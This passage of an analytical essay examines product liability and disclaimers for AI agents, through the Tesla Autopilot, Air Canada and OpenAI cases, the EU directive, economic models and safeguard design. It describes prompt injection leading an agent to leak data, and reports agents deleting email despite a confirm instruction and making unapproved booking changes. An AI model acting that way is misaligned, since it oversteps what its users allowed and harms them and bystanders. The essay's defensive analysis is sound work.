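A maker can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger. "Use at your own risk" is a weak defense here because it doesn't name the danger. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how closely a court may look at the wording and placement of a warning.

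In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to find it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

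In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused Tesla's request to reject the failure-to-warn claim before trial. Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom found these closer to instructions than to warnings because they didn't mention what could happen to someone who ignored them. In Florida, a warning should refer to the serious dangers, such as injury or death.

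The owner's manual did mention injury and death, and its warnings seemed "accurate, clear, and unambiguous" to Bloom. McGee hadn't read them. Normally that would end the claim, because a warning's bad wording can't cause an accident if nobody read it. But an expert witness testified that the electronic manual was hard to get to, so a jury could blame Tesla for McGee not reading it.

Agent makers could face the same argument if they describe a danger only on a support page. The browser studies would help show that they should have expected hardly anyone to read the page.

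Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash. That danger was less obvious, partly because of the system's name and because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said cars with it were safer than human drivers. Advertising can therefore create a need for a clearer warning.

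The ruling also dealt with the status label "beta". Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, thought Tesla had put drivers at risk by letting them use beta software. Bloom excluded this opinion because Moore hadn't explained why beta software is more dangerous than finished software, or shown that carmakers agree on what the word means. This helped Tesla, but the same vagueness could hurt a maker that relies on "experimental" as a warning, because it is hard to argue that users knew about a danger if nobody can say what danger the word refers to.

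### Defective design

A product can be defective even if it has a perfect warning. American courts often turn to the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law. Under comment j of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), a product wasn't defective if it carried a warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The third Restatement (1998) rejects this. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". In comment l, the institute adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". *Remove Child Before Washing* points to the obvious conflict between the two comments. If a maker can't reasonably design a risk out, a good warning is normally enough.

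In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied the newer approach to a very clear warning. A red and yellow label warned against ever mounting the 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Roberto Martinez did so while leaning over the tyre, and it exploded. He had thought the rim was the right size, and there was no evidence that the safety equipment mentioned on the label was available.

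The tyre's maker, Goodrich, argued that nobody who followed the label would have been hurt, but the court upheld the award of compensation. The jury had heard that competitors were using a stronger wire in the edge of the tyre by the early 1980s, and that Goodrich had adopted it in 1991, a year after making the tyre that exploded. The court treated the label as evidence for the jury to weigh against the rest. The dissenting judges thought this warning was enough to make the tyre reasonably safe, and pointed out that few such accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it.

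Comment l gives practical reasons to prefer a safer design over a warning. The warning may not reach users, or they may be inattentive or unwilling to follow it. The research on permission prompts supports this. In one of the Restatement's examples, a worker loses balance on the back of a garbage truck and gets a foot caught in the machinery. A sign can't stop someone from falling, but a guard could keep the foot out. Prompt injection is similar because even a careful user can't see instructions hidden in a web page, but the maker can limit what the agent can do after reading them.

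A maker could reply that the safer design would ruin the product, since Texas law doesn't require makers to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. OpenClaw's stricter configuration, for example, stops the agent from running any commands, so the fact that it isn't the default would be weak evidence of a defect. A maker would have more trouble defending an agent that permanently deletes files when it could move them to a recoverable folder.

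Not every state requires proof of an alternative design. Minnesota doesn't make it part of the basic case, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998). In Florida, injured people can instead show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The word "experimental" might help a maker under that test by lowering expectations, but confident advertising would raise them again.

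Courts also have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. A missing safeguard in an AI agent seems closer to a design flaw than to an expressed idea.

### The Tesla verdict and the appeal

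Bloom also let the jury consider several design claims against Tesla. The manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on elsewhere. Tesla had the technology to prevent this, according to Moore, and at least two other manufacturers already restricted their systems. The car had shut Autopilot off 23 times in three months because McGee wasn't paying attention. McGee often got it back by parking briefly and setting off again.

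A maker that tells people to use a setting only on an isolated machine but lets them turn it on anywhere could face a similar claim. Its instructions would be evidence that it knew the setting was unsafe elsewhere.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The judgment of about $243 million consists of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

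Tesla maintains that it gave extensive warnings and that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Business groups support Tesla's appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could have caused other accidents through false alarms. They also warn that companies will stop adding safety features if each one leads juries to demand more. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million.

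The appeal was still pending in summer 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the appeals court reverses the verdict, the case will be a much less useful guide. Even in the 2025 ruling, Bloom decided only that a reasonable jury could find for the victims.

### Negligence

In a negligence suit, which claims that the maker failed to take reasonable care, a disclaimer can serve as a waiver, in which the user gives up the right to sue, or as evidence that the maker took care. American courts tend to read waivers narrowly and often refuse to apply them to extreme carelessness. "Use at your own risk" doesn't mention the maker's own mistakes, so a court might well find it too vague to excuse them.

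A Canadian case did not decide that companies can't disclaim what their AI systems say, though it is sometimes taken to show this. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if the trip was over. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

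In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

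The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced a copy, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether they would have protected the airline. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning could easily apply to a shop that lets an AI agent answer customers. The agent's maker may have told the shop to use it at its own risk, but the shop's customers never agreed to that.

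In *Walters v. OpenAI*, disclaimers helped the company. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, 2026). Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025 (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

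The court ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. And Walters couldn't recover damages because he had admitted he suffered no actual harm.

The disclaimers and Riehl's own knowledge both supported the first reason. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that Riehl knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up and that its data ended before the lawsuit began, and that he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The warnings also counted as evidence against actual malice, as did OpenAI's work to reduce errors.

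OpenAI would have won against Walters even without the warnings, because he had no damages to recover, though its law firm, Gibson Dunn, gives the warnings much of the credit. Eric Goldman considers the case so weak that lawyers can learn little from it about stronger ones. He adds that if disclaimers were enough by themselves, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

The court's view of negligence may matter more for AI agents. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew ChatGPT would make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. People who sue for negligence over an agent's mistake will probably have to show what a careful company would have done differently.

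OpenAI's disclaimers counted against Walters's defamation claim even though he had never agreed to them, because defamation depends on how the reader understands a statement. But when an agent deletes a folder, the damage is the same whether or not anyone believed the agent. And if an agent publishes an attack on someone, as one did to a Matplotlib volunteer, readers probably won't have seen the disclaimer from the agent's maker.

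### Assumption of risk

A maker can defend itself by arguing that the injured person knew about the danger and chose to accept it. There is a serious case for respecting such choices. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) describes personal autonomy and consumer choice as interests that may sometimes outweigh safety, since people may want a cheaper but less safe product. Similarly, someone might prefer a powerful AI agent with few safeguards.

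This defence usually requires that the person understood the particular danger, so "at your own risk" does little to support it. A user who turned on bypass mode after reading that the agent could erase the whole disk would have a far weaker case. A specific warning therefore protects the maker better than a vague disclaimer, and also gives the user a chance to avoid the harm.

Users can promise to take responsibility without being told about the danger. McGee admitted being responsible for driving safely, but also described Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom concluded that a jury could doubt whether McGee understood the system's limits. A user who has accepted a notice calling them "solely responsible" for an agent may likewise not know what the agent can do wrong.

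Many states no longer treat assumption of risk as a complete defence, and instead reduce compensation by the injured person's share of the blame. A user with a $10,000 loss who was 40% at fault would get $6,000. In some states, a user who was mostly at fault would get nothing.

### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who make it. Benavides Leon and Angulo hadn't bought a Tesla or accepted any terms, so nothing McGee had agreed to could take away their right to sue. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes theirs as the first Autopilot case with a third-party victim.

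Even a buyer's waiver often fails if someone gets hurt. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, sellers of new products can't use disclaimers to block a valid product-liability claim for harm to people. The section doesn't cover damage to property.

Being an outsider can also be a disadvantage. The victims claimed that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot, but Bloom dismissed the claim because Tesla owed them no duty that could support it, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*. A stranger harmed by an agent may therefore be unable to sue over false advertising that only the user relied on.

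The stranger can also sue the user. The jury assigned McGee the other 67% of the blame for the crash. Someone who carelessly gives an agent access to other people's data could similarly owe them compensation, regardless of what the maker owes.

### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the European Union's product-liability rules from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The old rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before that date, but a later software update that substantially changes an older agent could bring it under the new rules.

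Under the directive, people who suffer damage must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. A free product can be covered if its maker supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Information isn't a product, so the rules may not cover a chatbot's wrong answer, even though they cover damage from an agent's actions.

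Article 15 prevents makers from limiting or excluding this liability by contract. "Use at your own risk" therefore has no effect as a waiver, even against a user who clicked "accept". It can still matter slightly as evidence, because courts must consider a product's labelling when deciding whether it is defective.

Under the directive's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what safety the public at large is entitled to expect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a user who isn't concentrating. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so the maker of an "experimental" agent can't avoid liability simply because AI is unpredictable.

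A maker can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may withhold this defence in some circumstances. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, since makers describe that danger in their own warnings. Courts may also reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, so a clear instruction that the user ignored could lower the amount the maker owes, even though a disclaimer can't.

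The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data is used for work, even partly |
| Deleted data that the user can restore free of charge | Usually no financial loss to compensate |
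| Leaked data, with no other harm | No, but data-protection law may apply |
| Purely financial loss | No |

The last row excludes some of the most likely accidents. If an agent buys the wrong plane ticket, the user loses only money, which is not on the list of covered damage, and would have to rely on other laws.

AI systems are hard for outsiders to examine, so the directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent might include its logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is still too technically complex to prove in the usual way, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can challenge these presumptions.

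### Open-source makers

The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial activity, but charging for the software does. So does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

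A company that builds volunteers' code into a commercial product is liable for any defects in that code, and the volunteers are not. A hobbyist's agent could therefore be exempt while a company selling a version of the same agent is fully liable. A project such as OpenClaw could be harder to classify if companies sponsored it or offered paid services around it.

American law has a roughly similar limit. The Third Restatement applies to people "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", as Ausness quotes it, which probably leaves out someone who shares code as a hobby. Volunteers can still face negligence claims in the US and the EU. Open-source licences usually supply the code "as is" and disclaim liability, which may protect volunteers against claims from users but not from a stranger who never accepted the licence. Many volunteers couldn't afford to pay much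 compensation, so a victim who wins might collect little.

### One agent, deleted files and a leaked address

Suppose a company launches an agent in January 2027 for $20 a month. The download page calls it "experimental", provides it "as is" and tells people to use it at their own risk. A user named Mia asks it to free up space on a laptop, and it permanently deletes her family photos and business invoices, none of which are backed up. Rival agents move deleted files to a folder from which users can restore them. Mia's agent then follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends a stranger the home address of her friend Tom.

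| Loss | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia's photos | Doubtful, and the disclaimer may defeat the claim | Covered if the agent was defective |
| Mia's invoices | Doubtful, for the same reasons | Not covered by the directive |
| Tom's address, with no further harm | Difficult to claim | Possible claim under data-protection law |
| Tom's injuries, if the stranger attacks him | Possible claim, and the disclaimer doesn't bind him | Covered if a defect caused the injuries |

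In the US, "as is" would probably defeat Mia's claim that the agent wasn't fit for ordinary use. If the company had promised that the agent always asks before deleting anything, the disclaimer probably wouldn't cancel that promise. Mia could also argue that the company failed to warn users that the agent might delete files, but she would have to show that a proper warning would have changed the outcome, perhaps because she would have made a backup.

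The design claim looks stronger, because a recoverable folder would cost little and keep the agent useful. But American courts generally don't allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses, and a court might treat lost files that way. Mia would then have only a contract claim, and the disclaimer could leave Mia with nothing even if the argument about bad design was good.

In the EU, the disclaimer wouldn't prevent a claim for the photos. Suppose recovering them costs €800 and Mia had ignored a clear instruction to make a backup. If a court put a quarter of the blame on her, the company would owe €600. Compensation for the photos' sentimental value would depend on national law. The invoices fall outside the directive because Mia used them for work.

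Tom never accepted the disclaimer, but in the US he would still struggle to win a lawsuit over the leak alone, because the usual privacy claim requires private facts to reach the public, not just one stranger. In the EU, he could seek compensation from the company if it had broken data-protection law and he could show that this harmed him.

If the stranger used the address to attack Tom, Tom could sue the company in either place over the agent's design, and perhaps sue Mia for carelessness. The company would probably argue that the attacker, not the agent, caused the injuries. Under the directive, the attacker's role wouldn't reduce what the company owed, but Tom would still have to show that a defect in the agent helped cause his injuries.

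If a volunteer had written the same agent and given it away outside any commercial activity, neither Mia nor Tom could use the directive against the volunteer. They would have to prove negligence, and the "as is" licence might hinder Mia's claim but would not hinder Tom's.

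## How disclaimers change what makers do

In the example of Mia's photos, the company could have prevented the loss cheaply by having its agent move deleted files to a recoverable folder. A company may be less likely to make that kind of fix if a disclaimer protects it in court from having to pay for accidents, so the disclaimer could leave its agent more dangerous.

### When a repair pays

In the simplest economic argument, the maker cares only about cost, and repairing a defect removes the danger completely. The maker fixes the defect if the repair costs less than p × L × s, where p is the chance that the defect causes harm, L is the size of the loss, and s is the share of the loss that the maker bears.

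Suppose a defect has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million loss, and a repair costs $50,000. The expected loss is $200,000. A maker that bears all of it (s = 1) saves money by making the repair. If a disclaimer cuts s to 0.1, the maker expects to pay only $20,000, so it leaves the defect alone and other people bear the remaining $180,000. The repair costs the maker more than it saves once s falls below 0.25, even though it would prevent four times as much harm as it costs.

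### Reputation, prices and careful users

A maker can also lose customers after an accident. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give examples in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a government study later found that the drivers were at fault.

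In the example, the maker with the disclaimer would pay for the repair if an accident cost it at least $3 million in future profits, because a 1% chance of that loss adds $30,000 to the $20,000 it already expects to pay. If the public connected only one accident in five with the agent, each of those accidents would have to cost the maker at least $15 million in future profits.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that reputation is a weak incentive for safety when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace. Reputation should therefore give makers more reason to prevent file deletions than data leaks, which users are less likely to notice.

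Informed users could also protect themselves by paying less for a dangerous product. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 in accident losses. Buyers who understood this would pay for the guard, so the maker would include it even without the threat of a lawsuit.

By the same reasoning, lower prices can cancel out what a maker gains from a disclaimer. If the agent has 10,000 users, the disclaimer shifts $180,000 onto them, or $18 each. Users who knew this would pay $18 less, so the maker would lose in revenue what it saved through the disclaimer. Users wouldn't need to be fully informed, because a discount of $3 each would be enough to make the repair worth its cost to the maker.

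The label "Experimental, use at your own risk" doesn't help anyone work out whether the right discount is $3 or $18. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that most users look after their own security so badly that nobody should rely on them to demand better software. Users of a free agent can't demand a lower price, but they can stop using it. Strangers such as Mia's friend Tom can't put pressure on a maker by refusing to buy, which is why Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims aren't customers.

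Polinsky and Shavell are much more sceptical about liability to customers. For each of the widely sold products that researchers had studied, liability had produced no measurable improvement in safety, and legal expenses came to more than a dollar for every dollar that victims received. The safety finding is a problem for the simple model, which predicts that makers will take more care when s is higher. But drugs and cars, two of Polinsky and Shavell's main examples, are regulated much more closely than AI agents. Liability may improve safety more where there are fewer rules.

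Making users bear the loss can also make them more careful. A 1994 American law ended makers' liability for small aircraft at least 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this change to study owners and pilots, since makers could no longer redesign planes they had sold decades earlier. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that accidents became about 13.6% less likely.

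If a disclaimer made an agent's users more careful to the same degree, the expected loss in the example would fall by about $27,000, whereas the repair would have prevented all $200,000. Users would probably respond less than pilots, who are trained, know what can go wrong and are protecting their own lives.

In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) compared several policies for software security and found that making vendors pay for users' losses wasn't an effective way to improve overall welfare in the short run.

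### Volunteers who might publish nothing

A volunteer who gives an agent away has no revenue to set against a $200,000 expected loss, and may not have $50,000 for a repair either. Under full liability, the volunteer's sensible choice would be not to publish the agent. But if the agent is worth $1 million to its users, they would be better off with the defective agent than without it.

Liability can drive makers away, as the history of small aircraft shows. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that American makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and estimates that this cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and more people bought home-built planes, which crash more often. Viscusi adds in *Liability* that victims or their families sued aircraft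 companies after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents.

If liability drove agents off the market, some users might likewise keep running old versions that nobody maintains, or build their own. But aircraft makers were businesses facing expensive lawsuits over deaths, so their history is only a rough guide to what volunteers would do. There appears to be no study of how many volunteers would stop publishing software if they couldn't disclaim liability.

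Musser (2025) describes renewed interest in a federal law that would make software developers liable for harm from flawed code, so American lawmakers may have to consider whether to protect volunteers. The argument for protecting them doesn't extend to a company that charges $20 a month, because it can pay for repairs out of its revenue.

### Disclosure as a licence

People who work for a maker usually care about its users as well as its costs. A warning could make them care less about users if they feel that users have accepted the danger. The best evidence for this effect comes from experiments on financial conflicts of interest.

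In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 students play a game about the value of the coins in six jars. Some students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed its value. They earned more for accurate guesses.

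The researchers randomly assigned some advisers to earn more when the estimator was accurate and the rest to earn more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the groups with the second incentive, a note in large, bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed it. Advisers also earned money for making accurate private estimates. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Shared interest in accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
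| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Individual guesses were further off, and estimators earned less, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

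Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. They may also have exaggerated strategically, because they expected estimators to discount whatever they said.

Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it in handwriting suggested $255,394. The researchers later published this work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

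The finding about advisers held up in a 2019 direct replication by Sunita Sah, which FORRT classes as successful on its page for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice about house prices after a disclosure. She found little or no sign that it changed the estimators' guesses or accuracy, but when she pooled her results with the original ones, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

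Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure made advisers less biased. Advisers in these experiments could lose their reputation, face penalties or follow a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that the experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is reasonable because people outside a laboratory rarely find out for certain whether bad advice was deliberate.

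Software makers resemble both groups of advisers. They have reputations to lose, and security researchers examine popular agents closely. But when an agent fails, outsiders often can't tell whether its maker was careless or the problem was hard to prevent.

The students' situation also differs greatly from a maker's. The students disclosed a motive and gave advice for a few dollars. A maker that calls its agent "experimental" discloses something about the product, and its developers decide which defects to fix. In a company, a lawyer may write the disclaimer and an engineer who has never read it may decide what to fix. The licensing effect seems most likely when the same small team does both, or when a manager can answer a safety objection by pointing to the label.

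A small licensing effect could still matter if a decision is close. Suppose the maker in the example bears 10% of the loss, and its staff care enough about users to act as if it bore another 20%. They then treat the danger as a $60,000 cost and make the $50,000 repair. If the label halves their concern for users, the cost they act on falls to $40,000 and they skip the repair.

Nobody appears to have tested this on software developers. A company could do so by telling a random half of its teams that their tools will carry an "experimental" label, then comparing how many safety defects each half fixes.

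### Void terms that still discourage claims

The maker's share of the loss depends on both the law and how many people claim what they are legally owed. If the law puts the whole loss on the maker but victims claim only a fifth of it, s is 0.2, and the $50,000 repair doesn't pay. A disclaimer with no legal force could reduce claims in this way if people believe it.

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested this with leases. In the first of three experiments, 397 people in Massachusetts imagined renting a flat and signed a lease. Each person was randomly assigned a lease with a clause accepting the landlord's liability for negligence, a clause disclaiming it, or neither. Massachusetts law makes such a disclaimer void. The participants then imagined that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had ruined their television.

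The 105 people in the second experiment could search the internet and got a $2 bonus if they correctly answered whether the landlord had to pay. In the third experiment, some of the 405 participants read a clear explanation of the law.

| | Lease accepted liability | Lease was silent | Lease had a void disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would just pay for the television (first experiment) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
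| Searched online (second) | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Believed the landlord had to pay (second) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Would just pay, no explanation of the law (third) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Would just pay, after an explanation (third) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The void disclaimer strongly affected what people believed. Its effect on what they would do is less certain, because results for a silent lease and a disclaimer differed by only seven points in the first experiment and nine in the third. Much of the difference between 2% and 23% came from the protection stated in the first lease, a right tenants might not have known they had.

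In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found a much larger effect on intentions. They asked 100 people to imagine that a car dealer had promised a loan without fees and then charged $2.99 for every payment. When the unread contract disclosed the fee, 73% said they would put up with it and 10% said they would take legal action. When the contract didn't mention the fee, 15% said they would put up with it and 57% said they would take legal action.

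Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude that fine print may also protect dishonest sellers' reputations, but their data only partly support this. Fewer people planned to complain to the company or take similar steps when the contract disclosed the fee (8%) than when it didn't (32%), but about as many planned to damage the company's reputation (10% and 13%).

All of these people said what they would do in an imagined dispute over a modest sum. Someone whose AI agent had destroyed irreplaceable business records might be more willing to consult a lawyer.

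Timing makes the problem worse. Furth-Matzkin cites a study in which only one or two in 1,000 software buyers looked at the licence before buying. By contrast, 51% of Massachusetts tenants who reported a rental problem said the problem had led them to look at their lease. If users of agents behave similarly, hardly any will read "use at your own risk" early enough for it to make them more careful, but many may read it after something goes wrong and then give up a claim. In the European Union, that could include claims that the disclaimer cannot legally block.

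A maker has little reason to remove a void disclaimer. American law doesn't usually penalise a company for writing one, as *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* points out. At worst, a court will normally ignore the term and enforce the rest of the contract.

### Telling a safety measure from a liability shield

In the model, a safety measure lowers the chance of harm (p) or the size of the loss (L), while a liability shield lowers the maker's share of that loss (s). Outsiders can't measure these directly and can only guess at a company's motives, but four signs help them tell a safety measure from a liability shield.

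A warning meant to prevent accidents should name a hazard and an action that avoids it, because otherwise users won't know what to do differently. It should also appear when users are deciding whether to take that action, since a warning they find only after an accident can affect their legal claims but can't prevent the harm.

Testing the text is a more demanding sign that a maker wants to prevent accidents. Such a maker needs to know whether users behave more safely after seeing it, whereas a disclaimer can discourage claims even if nobody read it beforehand. The last sign is safer default settings alongside the text. These protect people who don't read anything, and they are harder to fake because they can make the product less convenient.

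| Text | Names a hazard and an action | Appears at the choice | Published test of conduct | Safer default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome's redesigned connection warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the prominent button leads back |
| Claude Code's bypass-mode warning | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes, the mode is off |
| Windows pop-up for agents | Vague hazard, no action | Yes | None found | Yes, the setting is off |
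| "Use Copilot at your own risk" | No | No, it is in the terms of use | None found | Not tied to a setting |

The signs can't prove what a maker intended. A company might name a specific hazard because its lawyers know that courts give specific warnings more weight than vague ones.

A single warning can also reduce harm and limit the maker's liability. NVIDIA's instruction to use a machine without personal data makes harm less likely, and it lets NVIDIA argue that a user who ignored it is partly to blame. Suppose a warning like this lowers the probability of harm in the example, p, from 0.01 to 0.004 and the maker's share of the loss, s, from 1 to 0.5. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $80,000, of which the maker bears $40,000.

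Whether the warning helps users depends on what the maker would have done without it. If the repair costs $50,000, the maker would make it without the warning, which would remove the danger. With the warning, it skips the repair to save money, and users face an expected loss of $80,000. If the repair costs $250,000, the maker wouldn't make it in either case, and the warning prevents $120,000 of harm.

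A specific warning about prompt injection can leave users better off, because makers don't appear to have a complete fix for it. Permanent deletion is easier to fix, since a maker can build a folder that lets users recover deleted files. If a warning lets the maker avoid building that folder, users could be worse off than with no warning at all.

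## What makes a warning protective

Safety engineers treat a warning as a last resort. They first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the people it could hurt, and they warn people only about the danger that remains. For an AI agent that might delete files, removing the hazard means making it unable to delete them, and a guard could be a folder from which deleted files can be recovered. A notice that the agent may delete files leaves the hazard in place and works only if the user reads, understands and follows it.

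### Limits that work without the user's attention

Makers can't yet stop agents from following hidden instructions, but they can limit the harm this does. Simon Willison points out that an attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can reach private data, reads text that strangers could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, however easy the agent is to fool. Strangers can always write to an agent that reads email, so its maker has to limit either the mail it reads or its ways of sending information out.

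Official guidance on agents mostly consists of limits like these. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, advises developers to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs for approved tasks, and to prevent it from changing those permissions. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) advises OpenClaw users to run several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for coding, instead of a single "all-powerful" one.

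A separate account limits what a hijacker can reach. If the agent has its own email address, it can read only the messages that its owner forwards. IMDA also recommends keeping passwords away from the agent. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, and another service swaps in the real password, so even a hijacked agent has no password to reveal.

An isolated machine, like the one in NVIDIA's notice, protects the user's files. IMDA warns that a container, which separates programs on the same computer, may not be enough by itself, because containers share parts of the operating system and a program can sometimes break out. According to DIGIT, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes levels of isolation up to dedicated hardware and warns that agents might find weaknesses in the barriers.

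Undo helps when the other limits fail. The six agencies tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But an agent can do things that its user can't undo. ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse the removal, and neither could the customer, who had never seen a label.

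Confirmation makes most sense for rare acts such as IMDA's examples of making payments, deleting critical data and sending messages on an organisation's behalf. If a user asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", it should show which files it would delete and wait for approval. IMDA wants software outside the agent to enforce this step where possible, because an agent can "forget" an instruction to ask. Summer Yue's agent deleted her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

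| Measure | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited permissions | Deletion by an agent that can only read | Misuse of whatever the agent can still reach |
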